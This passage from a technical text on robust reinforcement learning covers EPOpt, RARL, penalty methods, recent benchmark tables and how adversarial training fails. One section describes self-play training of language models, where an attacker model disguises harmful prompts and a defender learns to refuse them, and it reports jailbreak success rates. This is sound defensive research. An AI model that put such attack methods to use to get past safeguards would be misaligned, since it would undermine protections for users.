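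A neural network replaces the table. It computes a value or an action from the state using the same weights for every state, so what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. But the inner problem of finding the worst transition at every step remains. In *ADARL*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) call this search computationally prohibitive as the state and action spaces grow. They add that methods that estimate the worst case by sampling need several next states for each state and action, while an ordinary run supplies one. The KL formula from the previous section doesn't help in many robot simulators, because it reweights the next states that the nominal model can produce, and a simulator without randomness produces only one for each state and action.

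Practical methods therefore approximate the inner minimum. A program can sample environments and train on those where the policy did badly, or it can train a second network to make the policy do badly. It can also penalise the policy wherever a small perturbation could change its action a lot, without searching for bad runs. Most of the methods below build on *policy gradients*, in which the program runs the current policy, identifies which actions led to more reward than expected, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is a version that limits how far one update may change the policy, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a related method that needs less computation.

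### EPOpt: sample environments and keep the worst

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) begins with a probability distribution over the simulator's parameters, four of them for the hopping robot.

| | Torso mass | Ground friction | Joint damping | Joint inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Highest | 9.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
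| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The lowest and highest values mark out a box-shaped uncertainty set, and the means and standard deviations determine how often training visits each part of it. Each update then goes as follows:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each of the 240 environments, for up to 1,000 steps.
3. Sort the runs by return and find the level that marks off the worst fraction $\epsilon$.
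4. Discard every run above that level.
5. Update the policy with TRPO, using only the runs that remain.

This $\epsilon$ corresponds to $\alpha$ in CVaR. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the program discards 216 runs and learns from the other 24. Using $\epsilon=0.1$ from the start made learning unstable, because a policy that cannot hop yet needs some good runs to learn from. The first 100 of the 200 updates therefore use $\epsilon=1$, which keeps all the runs.

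Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the finished policies on a grid of parameter values. The last row of the table is for a policy trained with TRPO on only the mean parameters.

| $\epsilon$ | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |
| 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
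| Mean parameters only | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |

With $\epsilon=1$ the method is plain domain randomisation, which alone nearly doubles the mean return. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.1 reduces the mean by 5% but doubles the 10th percentile. The gain at the 5th percentile is much smaller, so even the more cautious policy does badly in part of the grid.

Sampling may be part of the reason. Suppose a policy fails only when all four parameters are in the worst tenth of their distributions at once. If the program draws them independently, that happens about once in 10,000 draws, or two or three times in the 24,000 runs of the last 100 updates. Such a rare failure hardly affects training, although it alone would determine the max-min objective. The method also makes only one run per environment, so it ranks individual runs rather than environments, and an unlucky run in an easy environment can take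 the place of a typical run in a hard one.

In another test, every training environment had a torso mass of 6 and only the other three parameters varied. The policy still coped with a broad range of torso masses, but a narrower one than when torso mass also varied in training. So the policy gained some robustness to a parameter outside the uncertainty set.

### RARL: alternate protagonist and adversary

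A learned adversary searches for bad cases rather than relying on sampling to produce them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) observe in their survey, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, that many methods meant for natural uncertainty train the policy against an adversary that imitates that uncertainty. Much of this work is modeled on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the method of Pinto and colleagues.

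At each time step both networks receive the true state $s_t$. The protagonist $\pi$ chooses the robot's joint torques, the adversary $\nu$ chooses forces on its body, and the simulator applies both. The protagonist receives the task's reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. Training alternates between them:

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Collect a batch of $N_{\text{traj}}$ runs in which both act, and update the protagonist with TRPO to raise its return. Do this $N_\pi$ times.
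3. Hold the protagonist fixed. Collect fresh runs and update the adversary with TRPO to raise *its* return, which lowers the protagonist's. Do this $N_\nu$ times.
4. Go back to step 2, for $N_{\text{iter}}$ rounds in all, and keep the protagonist.

While one network is fixed, it is part of the other's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train each network in turn. Both networks have to keep learning because a protagonist that always trains against the same adversary may only learn to handle that adversary's behavior.

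The target is an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. With $R(\pi,\nu)$ for the protagonist's expected return, the equilibrium value $R^*$ satisfies

$$R^*=\max_\pi\min_\nu R(\pi,\nu)=\min_\nu\max_\pi R(\pi,\nu).$$

The order of moves no longer matters, because RARL's policies can randomise. In the corridor with two doors, the agent earned 4.74 instead of 4.29 when the adversary moved first, because the adversary had to commit to one door. If it could choose where to hide the reward by coin toss, the agent would earn 4.29 in either order. Solving for the equilibrium directly would require solving a small game at every data point, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the action spaces. The alternating updates are meant to reach the equilibrium but aren't guaranteed to.

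On the factory machine, the adversary may add up to 0.10 to the nominal $p$. At first it adds little, so the protagonist learns to run fast. The adversary then learns to add the full 0.10, and the protagonist switches to slow, which brings the pair to equilibrium. But a slow machine never breaks, so the adversary's reward no longer depends on how much it adds. If that amount drifts below 0.061, the protagonist's best reply is fast again, which is one way training can become unstable.

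Before any of this starts, the user of RARL has to set:

- the points on the body where the adversary may push, and in which directions;
- the largest force it may use;
- the numbers of updates per turn, $N_\pi$ and $N_\nu$, the number of runs per update and the number of rounds;
- the size of both networks and the settings of TRPO.

The contact points and the force limit define the uncertainty set, and the update counts determine how thoroughly the adversary searches it. In practice, the update counts matter almost as much as the contact points and the force limit. An adversary with too few updates never finds the worst pushes that its force limit allows, so the protagonist trains against a milder set than the one specified. Pinto and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained for 500 rounds (100 for the easy pendulum task), and chose TRPO's settings by grid search.

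### The 2017 experiments

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compares RARL with TRPO trained without an adversary on five simulated tasks, using 50 policies per task trained from different random seeds. The returns below are for each method's best policy in the standard environment, without adversarial forces.

| Task | Numbers in the state | What the adversary controls | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
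| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 2 force components, on the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6, on the torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 3, on the centre | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 11 | 2, on the foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4, on both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, and about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. This was a surprise at the time because, in theory, robustness should reduce performance in the nominal environment. But the evidence is weak, because each figure describes the single best policy out of many. The ± is the spread of that policy's returns, so it doesn't show whether another 50 seeds would rank the methods in the same order. The averages over all seeds are more informative, and RARL's were higher on the four harder tasks. Part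 of that advantage may have little to do with robustness. On tasks like Walker2d, only a small fraction of ordinary runs learned to walk stably, so a method that only made learning more reliable would also raise the average.

In their main tests, Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum and of the other robots' torsos (except the swimmer's) after training, then the ground friction for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. RARL's policies held up better as these values moved away from those used in training. When both mass and friction changed for Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL earned more reward for most combinations, but not all.

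The paper's most interesting result is that training against pushes also protected the policy against changes in mass and friction, although no training run had varied either. The adversary's behaviour suggests how. While the hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary learned to push against gravity and reduce friction. A foot that presses less hard has less grip, as it would on a slippery floor, so the uncertainty set already covered part of the friction test.

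The experiments don't prove that the learned adversary caused the improvement, because the baseline trained with no disturbances. Training with random pushes, or over a range of friction values as in EPOpt, might have worked as well. All the robots were simulated. None of the results guarantees worst-case performance, since a curve of returns over several masses covers only those masses.

### A penalty in place of the adversary

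The same alternation works when the adversary falsifies the protagonist's observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains an adversary whose action is an entire false state, and alternates its updates with the protagonist's. For HalfCheetah, the adversary must learn to choose 17 numbers at every step, which requires extra simulator runs.

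Zhang, Chen and colleagues had already found a way to do without one. Their theorem bounds the harm from false readings by how much those readings can change the policy's action probabilities. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the policy's value with true readings and $V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)$ its value under the worst readings from the permitted sets $B(s)$, then

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\right]\ \le\ C\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\text{TV}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right).$$

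A policy whose actions barely change within $B(s)$ can lose little, so they add a penalty on the change to the ordinary training loss. Total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions, and KL divergence, which bounds it, takes its place:

$$\text{loss}=\text{ordinary loss}+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{\lVert\hat s-s\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right)\right].$$

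The max is taken over the uncertainty set. All readings may be wrong at once, each by up to $\epsilon$, and the errors may differ at each step. The designer chooses $\epsilon$ and the weight $\lambda$ before training.

Suppose a policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its mean is 0.30 at the true reading. If an error within the permitted range can move the mean as far as 0.50, the penalty in that state is $\tfrac12(0.20/0.2)^2=0.5$. A policy half as sensitive would have a quarter of that penalty. To estimate the maximum penalty, the program can use *convex relaxation*, which computes limits that the network's output cannot cross for any reading within the permitted error. These limits are often wider than necessary, so the program may overestimate the penalty.

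The penalty discourages every change of action in proportion to its size, even when the change is harmless. A policy that ignores its readings incurs no penalty, so too large a $\lambda$ produces a robot that is steady but useless. The theorem supports penalizing these changes, but its constant is too large to help in choosing $\lambda$ or to guarantee much about the result. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct an error in the theorem and obtain $C=2\max|r|/(1-\gamma)^2$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is 20,000. If false readings can move only 1% of the action probability, the bound allows a loss of 200, although the maximum possible return is 100.

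The method therefore adjusts $\lambda$ during training. The user sets a tolerance for the loss under attack, such as 20% of the normal return. After each batch of runs, the program estimates an upper bound on this loss, then raises $\lambda$ if the estimate exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise. In practice the estimate leaves out some terms of the bound, and the actual loss can exceed the tolerance. One hopping policy with a tolerance of 20% lost 53% of its return to the strongest attack. A stricter tolerance isn't always safer. In a variant of the method on HalfCheetah, tightening the tolerance from 20% to 10% cut the return under one family of attacks from 4,680 to 888.

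### How methods from 2025 and 2026 compare

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of methods under false observations. It trained six methods with PPO for 2 million steps each, on identical networks, and tested every policy against 2,328 separately trained attackers. Two of the six methods train against a learned adversary. SA-ATLA is the 2021 method described above. In PA-ATLA, the adversary picks a harmful action, and a short calculation finds the false observation that pushes the policy towards that action. For the hopper, the adversary therefore chooses 3 numbers instead of 11.

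The rest modify the loss. SA-Reg is the penalty just described. Radial computes the ordinary loss as if false readings had made good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as the limits on the network's output allow. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case value of each action. Advis, the method that the paper proposes, reuses the runs PPO has already collected and gives each one the weight

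$$\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy under the most harmful readings. If those readings would have halved the probability of two recorded actions and left the others alone, the run counts for a quarter. The weighted average return estimates what the policy would earn under attack, and the loss penalises a low estimate or a large drop from the normal return. In long runs such products collapse to zero or explode, so the program works with short stretches of each run and raises $\epsilon$ gradually.

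Each pair in the table gives the return with true readings, then the return against the most damaging attacker. The last two rows are the methods with an adjustable $\lambda$, from the other 2026 paper, which used the same numbers of training steps and attackers. Training times are for HalfCheetah, where plain PPO takes 1.2 hours.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
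| SA-ATLA | 5401 → 343 | 3261 → 869 | 6132 → 222 | 2.5 |
| PA-ATLA | 4294 → 1934 | 3106 → 615 | 5781 → 1624 | 4.6 |
| SA-Reg | 4903 → 3796 | 3555 → 1129 | 6129 → 401 | 2.2 |
| Radial | 4054 → 4028 | 3487 → 859 | 3114 → 543 | 2.4 |
| WocaR-RL | 5666 → −89 | 3317 → 596 | 6403 → 185 | 2.5 |
| Advis | 4781 → 4111 | 2600 → 1569 | 4627 → 2155 | 0.9 |
| SA-Reg, adjustable $\lambda$ | 4983 → 4802 | 2276 → 1074 | 5763 → 3866 | 2.5 |
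| Radial, adjustable $\lambda$ | 5903 → 3728 | 2617 → 1487 | 5585 → 4644 | 3.0 |

(Advis's 0.9 hours owes something to larger batches. With batches close to the others' it took 1.7.)

Policies trained against learned adversaries do poorly here. On HalfCheetah, the simple fixed penalty gives a return of 3,796 under attack, about twice that of PA-ATLA and eleven times that of SA-ATLA, and takes less computing time. Walker2d is the exception, where PA-ATLA beats the fixed penalty by a wide margin. No method comes first on all three robots. A high normal return also doesn't show that a policy will hold up under attack, since WocaR-RL has the highest normal return on Walker2d and the lowest return under attack.

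These figures probably understate what training against learned adversaries can achieve. The comparison ran each method alone, whereas earlier work had often combined the others with the SA-Reg penalty, which can matter more than the choice of method. With the penalty, WocaR-RL's return under attack rises from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. The team that ran the comparison also designed the last three methods in the table. It used only three training seeds, and some spreads are very wide. The 2,155 for Advis on Walker2d, for example, has a standard deviation of 1,463.

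For perturbed actions there is a smaller comparison in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. The baseline is TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Against it stand the two methods of Tessler and colleagues, which train an adversary alongside the policy, and OA-TD3, which has no adversary network. OA-TD3 keeps the inner problem but makes it small. It trains a second value function towards the target

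$$r+\gamma\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta),$$

and a few steps of gradient descent find the worst change $\delta$ to the next action $a'$. The policy then maximises a blend of this pessimistic value and the ordinary one. The table again gives the return without perturbation, then the return under the strongest attack. For the jointly trained adversaries, each figure is the better of the two methods' results.

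| Task | TD3 | Jointly trained adversary | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 → 719 | 705 → 56 | 6228 → 2853 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 → 2941 | 1461 → 676 | 12088 → 3228 |
| Hopper | 3155 → 621 | 2865 → 806 | 3618 → 914 |
| Walker2d | 3953 → 740 | 2616 → 1070 | 4725 → 1172 |

Joint training helped under attack on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it lost 85% of the normal return, whereas RARL showed a gain in 2017. The two studies used different perturbations, base algorithms and tuning, so it is hard to say which explains the different results. OA-TD3's blend gives the ordinary value about half the weight, which must help its unperturbed results and makes its objective milder than strict max-min.

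### Language models trained against an attacker

The same game now serves to train language models, the networks behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests however a user disguises them. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model plays both sides. As attacker $\nu$ it writes a prompt $x$, as defender $\pi$ it writes a reply $y$, and a reward model scores the pair between −1 and 1:

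$$\min_{\nu}\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

They prove that at an equilibrium the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0, which means the reply is safe. A flat refusal scores 0, so the defender can guarantee 0 by always refusing, and the equilibrium value cannot be lower. If some prompt drew a reply that scored below 0, the attacker would send that prompt every time and push the value below 0, which is a contradiction.

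During training, the attacker rewrites seed prompts to make harmful requests stealthier and harmless ones look suspicious. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful and half are harmless. A separate classifier judges the prompt and the reply. The defender is rewarded for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker is rewarded when the defender fails at any of these. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus for preserving the seed's intent, so the game is not exactly the zero-sum game of the theorem. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) departs further from the theorem's game, with separate networks for the attacker and defender and rewards that need not sum to zero.

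The uncertainty set here is implicit and consists of the single prompts that this attacker can produce from these seeds. The theorem's claim about "any prompt" assumes an attacker that could find every prompt, but the trained attacker covers far less. How much it covers depends on the training. Against a fixed defender, the attacker came to use one tactic for 86% of its prompts, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% when both sides kept learning.

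On a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, disguised harmful prompts from one test collection succeeded 74% of the time before this training and 37% after it. Comparable training on a fixed set of attacks lowered the rate only to 51%. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered fell from 99% to 97%.

Liu and colleagues also tried attacks that adapt to the model. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, fell from 22% to 11%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%, and it also fell less than PAIR's on the two smaller Qwen models. In the training game the attacker sends one prompt and receives one reply, so attacks over several turns are outside the uncertainty set. That may be why the defence helps less against X-Teaming, although X-Teaming was also the strongest of these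 attacks to begin with.

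## How adversarial training fails and how to correct it

RARL's alternating updates can fail to reach the intended equilibrium. The adversary may be too strong or too weak, the two networks may keep adapting to each other without converging, or the protagonist may learn to beat only one particular opponent. Some corrections help training reach the max-min policy, while others change the objective, so the resulting policy no longer protects against the worst environment in the original set.

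### An adversary that leaves nothing to learn

If the adversary can ruin every run whatever the protagonist does, all the runs earn the same low return, and a policy-gradient method has no better runs to learn from.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, saw adversarial training fail on a simulated motorway. The protagonist drives a car that has to merge from a ramp, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates. After about 20 training iterations, the adversary had learned to block the main lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there. Huang and colleagues measured this reward with the adversary switched off, so it was low because the protagonist had not learned to merge and drove to the end of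 the ramp instead.

This failure shows up as a learning curve that stays flat at the bottom of its range. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. They add that such an adversary biases the training data. For example, a robot that falls over at once collects plenty of data on falling and almost none on walking.

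Reducing the perturbation budget to correct this shrinks the uncertainty set everywhere, including where the protagonist could have coped with stronger perturbations. In an example from *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. It can recover from strong perturbations on open ground, but the same perturbations make crossing the bridge virtually impossible. A single budget can therefore be too small for most of the route and too large for the bridge.

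### Updates that go in circles

Even when the task stays solvable, the updates may not converge. A variant of the corridor with two doors shows why. Suppose the agent gains 1 if it picks the door with the reward and loses 1 if it picks the other. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent picks the right door minus the probability that it picks the left, and let $y$ be the same difference for where the adversary hides the reward. The agent's expected gain is then

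$$f(x,y)=xy.$$

At the equilibrium both sides toss a coin, so $x=y=0$. Away from it, each learner follows the slope of its own objective, with a step size $h$:

$$x\leftarrow x+h\,y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-h\,x.$$

If both players update at once, $x^2+y^2$ grows by a factor of $1+h^2$ each round, and $(x,y)$ spirals away from the equilibrium. If they take turns, the adversary's step uses the new $x$, so $x^2+hxy+y^2$ stays constant and $(x,y)$ circles the equilibrium forever. The table shows $(x,y)$ for $h=0.5$.

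| Round | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | (0.20, 0) | (0.06, −0.21) | (−0.19, −0.02) | (−0.08, 0.20) | (0.18, 0.04) |
| Both at once | (0.20, 0) | (0.05, −0.28) | (−0.37, −0.14) | (−0.28, 0.47) | (0.57, 0.50) |
| Both at once, with damping | (0.20, 0) | (0.08, −0.15) | (−0.08, 0) | (−0.03, 0.06) | (0.04, 0) |

In the last row, a small penalty for favouring one door changes the adversary's step to $y\leftarrow y-h(x+y)$, which makes the pair converge. Two of the corrections below have a similar effect.

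When training cycles, the return rises and falls without a trend and the policy keeps reversing its behaviour. The quality of the final policy then depends on when training stops. Longer turns don't help in this game. If each learner trains to completion before the other moves, the agent learns to always pick the right-hand door, the adversary moves the reward to the left, the agent follows, and the cycle repeats.

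In physical systems the result can be worse than a cycle. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and the costs are squares. They found that greedy alternating updates can easily destabilise the system. An example with one variable shows how this can happen. Let $s_t$ be the deviation from a target, $w_t$ the adversary's push, and $c$ the fraction of a deviation that remains after the controller's correction:

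$$s_{t+1}=c\,s_t+w_t.$$

The protagonist loses $s_t^2$ at each step, and the adversary has a penalty of $4w_t^2$ instead of a force limit. (The example omits any penalty for the controller's own effort.) A constant push of 1 eventually holds the deviation at $1/(1-c)$. With $c=0.8$ the deviation is 5, so the protagonist loses 25 per step while the adversary's penalty is only 4. Doubling the push quadruples the adversary's net gain, so the worst-case loss is infinite and an adversary that follows its gradient pushes harder and harder. With $c=0.4$ the deviation is 1.67 and the protagonist loses only 2.8 per step, which is less than the adversary's penalty, so the adversary does better not to push. The dividing line is $c=0.5$, where the controller amplifies a push by a factor of 2.

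Both controllers are stable without disturbances, so training against a weak adversary may well end at $c=0.8$. A controller that keeps the amplification below the limit is *robustly stabilising*, and Zhang, Hu and Başar's guarantee requires training to start from one. Their algorithm keeps the uncertainty set fixed and has two loops. The inner loop trains the adversary until it is the best response to the current controller, and the outer loop then changes the controller by one step. If the first controller is robustly stabilising, every later one is too, and the cost converges to the optimum.

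A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. The requirement to start from a controller that already withstands the adversary is also hard to meet, since for a walking robot, such a controller is roughly what the designer hoped to get from training.

### Overfitting to a single adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to lean north, and it still leans when the wind drops. In a simple model of this, the wind is $w=\pm1$, the robot's correction is $u$, and its loss is $(w+u)^2$. A robot that has learned $u=-1$ has a loss of 0 in the wind it trained with, 1 in calm air ($w=0$) and 4 in the opposite wind.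 A robot that stands upright ($u=0$) has a loss of 1 in either wind.

Adding randomness to the adversary doesn't solve this. A typical neural adversary draws each force from a normal distribution around some mean. If the spread is small, the robot can counter the mean, and if it is large, the gusts cancel out over time. Neither version can represent a steady wind that may come from either side. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train against a population:

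1. Give the protagonist and $n$ adversaries random weights.
2. At the start of each run, pick one adversary at random and keep it for the whole run.
3. After a batch of runs, update the protagonist on all of them, and each adversary only on the runs it took part in.
4. Repeat until training converges.

Once the protagonist learns to counteract wind from one side, another adversary can increase its reward by blowing from the other. The objective doesn't reward the adversaries for being different, so their variety comes from random starting weights and noise in the updates.

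The protagonist still targets the worst case when it maximises its average return over the population of adversaries. Every adversary minimises the same return under the same force limit, so at an equilibrium each one is a worst case and the average return equals the minimum. The drawback is that each adversary gets less training, since each of ten adversaries takes part in only a tenth of the runs.

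Vinitsky and colleagues found that training against a single adversary did not consistently make policies for three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant) more robust to changed dynamics, and newly trained adversaries could exploit those policies. Training against a population of adversaries improved robustness on all three robots. It worked about as well as domain randomisation, although domain randomisation trained policies directly on the ranges of mass and friction that the researchers used to tune every method.

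### Worst cases that the adversary misses

If $\hat\nu$ is the adversary that training found, then

$$R(\pi,\hat\nu)\ \ge\ \min_\nu R(\pi,\nu),$$

so the return against it can only overstate the policy's worst-case value. Suppose a robot earns 10 in calm air, 8 in a full north wind and 5 in a full south wind. An adversary that starts with a slight north wind and follows the slope ends at the full north wind. It reports a worst case of 8, when the real one is 5.

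The training curves can look good even when this failure occurs. Vinitsky and colleagues note that a high return may only mean that the adversary was weak, and a low one may mean that the protagonist was. They therefore chose their settings by testing on environments with changed mass and friction. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, freeze the finished protagonist and train a new adversary against it. If the return drops sharply, the original adversary had missed a weakness in the protagonist.

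The correction is to search harder, with more adversary updates per round or several random starts. In the wind example, five starts, each equally likely to fall on either side, all miss the south wind with probability 1/32. But in a problem with many dimensions, the harmful region may be so small that no practical number of starts finds it. A harder search can also cause the first failure again, as it did on the motorway, where the adversary made three updates for every protagonist update.

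### Making the protagonist the leader

In RARL, each protagonist update treats the adversary as if it would stay as it is, although in the max-min game the adversary responds to the policy. Huang and colleagues build that response into training by using a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. If $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the weights of the protagonist and the adversary, and $\psi^*(\theta)$ is the adversary's best response, the leader follows the slope

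$$\frac{d}{d\theta}R\bigl(\theta,\psi^*(\theta)\bigr)=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial\psi}.$$

The new second term accounts for how the adversary will react to the update. In the door game the exact reaction is an abrupt jump, so the algorithm needs a damping constant. If that constant is 1, the agent's slope changes from $y$ to $y-x$. The extra $-x$ pulls the agent back towards the coin toss, because favouring one door would lead the adversary to use the other. From the same starting point as in the table, the pair reaches (0.04, 0) after 12 rounds.

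Huang and colleagues also change what the adversary wants. It maximises

$$-w\,R(\theta,\psi)+(1-w)\,R^*(\psi),$$

where $R^*(\psi)$ is the highest return that any protagonist could earn in the environment that the adversary creates. Suppose the adversary can block the lane, so that nobody earns anything, or drive aggressively, so that the current protagonist earns 3 but a perfect one would earn 10. With $w=1$, the zero-sum game, it blocks the lane. With $w=0.5$, blocking scores 0 and aggressive driving scores 3.5, so the task stays solvable.

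A third network, the *oracle*, estimates $R^*$. In each iteration, the program runs the protagonist and the oracle separately against the adversary, updates the protagonist with the slope above, updates the adversary, and trains the oracle further in the new environment.

With $w=0.5$ on the motorway, the protagonist learned to merge and then immediately move into the far lane, away from the other car. Across different levels of aggressiveness in the other car, its mean reward was well above that of policies from both zero-sum and ordinary training. In a second task, a simulated moon lander whose engine commands arrive late, $w=0.4$ and $w=0.5$ gave robust policies. At 0.6 and 1 the policies were too cautious, and at 0 they weren't robust. These results come from five seeds per method on two fairly small tasks. The method also needs second derivatives for pairs of network parameters, about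 25 million for a network with 5,000 parameters.

The oracle changes the target of training, while the leader's slope affects only the path. With $w=0.5$, the adversary maximises *regret*, the gap between what the protagonist earned and what it could have earned. An environment that is harsh for every policy therefore no longer counts for much, even if a more careful policy would have lost slightly less there.

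### Adversaries that start out random

Reddi and colleagues keep the zero-sum game and vary the adversary's skill. Their adversary picks action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-Q(s,a)/\tau},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the protagonist's expected return after that action and $\tau$ is a *temperature*. Suppose one push leaves the protagonist a return of 8 and another leaves it 10. At a temperature of 10, the adversary chooses the more harmful push 55% of the time, at 1 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. Game theorists call such imperfect choice *bounded rationality*. An adversary behaves this way if it earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. In the door game, a bonus at temperature 1 has almost exactly the effect of the damping in the table.

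Training starts at a high temperature, which makes the adversary nearly random, and the program then lowers the temperature automatically. It draws temperatures from a probability distribution. After each round, it shifts the distribution as far towards zero as it can while keeping the protagonist's expected return above a threshold and changing the distribution only slightly.

Reddi and colleagues compared this method, QARL, with others on 15 simulated control tasks. The table shows the change relative to the standard algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) trained without an adversary.

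| Method | Return against a fresh adversary | Return with changed mass, friction and the like |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noise in the updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit raised automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Only QARL did better than ordinary training in both columns. The comparison with the fourth row is the most useful, because that method applies the same kind of automatic schedule to the adversary's strength. Raising the force limit changes the uncertainty set at every stage, whereas lowering the temperature, as QARL does, changes only how well the adversary searches the set.

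QARL therefore changes the course of training but not its final objective, as long as the temperature gets close to zero. If the return threshold is too high, the temperature stops falling early, and the final policy has trained only against an adversary that is far from optimal.

### Raising the radius in steps

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, train with a KL set and increase its radius $\epsilon$ as the protagonist progresses. They measure progress by the multiplier $\beta$ from the KL formula, which is the rate at which the worst-case average return falls as $\epsilon$ grows. When $\beta$ is high, the protagonist would lose a lot of return in a larger set. In the earlier worked example, $\beta$ was 8.27, so raising $\epsilon$ by 0.001 would lower the worst-case average by about 0.008.

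In each iteration, the program collects runs, updates a network that predicts the price, updates the policy with any standard algorithm, and then adjusts the radius:

$$\epsilon\leftarrow\epsilon-h\left[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta+2k\,(\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{target}})\right].$$

Here $\bar\beta$ is the average predicted price, $h$ is a step size, and $k$ is the strength of the pull towards the target radius. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a larger uncertainty set lowers the value of every later step as well.

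All the experiments used a target radius of 1, which is large enough that the adversary could raise the factory machine's breakdown probability from 5% to about 56%. The experiments covered four simulated robots and three algorithms, with a million training steps and five seeds each, and compared six other ways of treating the radius. These are the average returns for PPO when each physical parameter could differ from its nominal value by up to 50%.

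| Radius during training | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Humanoid | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PPO) | 386 | 611 | 127 | 416 |
| 1 throughout | 478 | 293 | 128 | 267 |
| Raised linearly to 1 | 134 | 512 | 137 | 413 |
| Raised when the value stops improving | 180 | 581 | 131 | 447 |
| Drawn at random between 0 and 1 | 448 | 368 | 132 | 313 |
| Favouring radii with a high price | 347 | 461 | 138 | 319 |
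| Self-paced | 935 | 636 | 215 | 474 |

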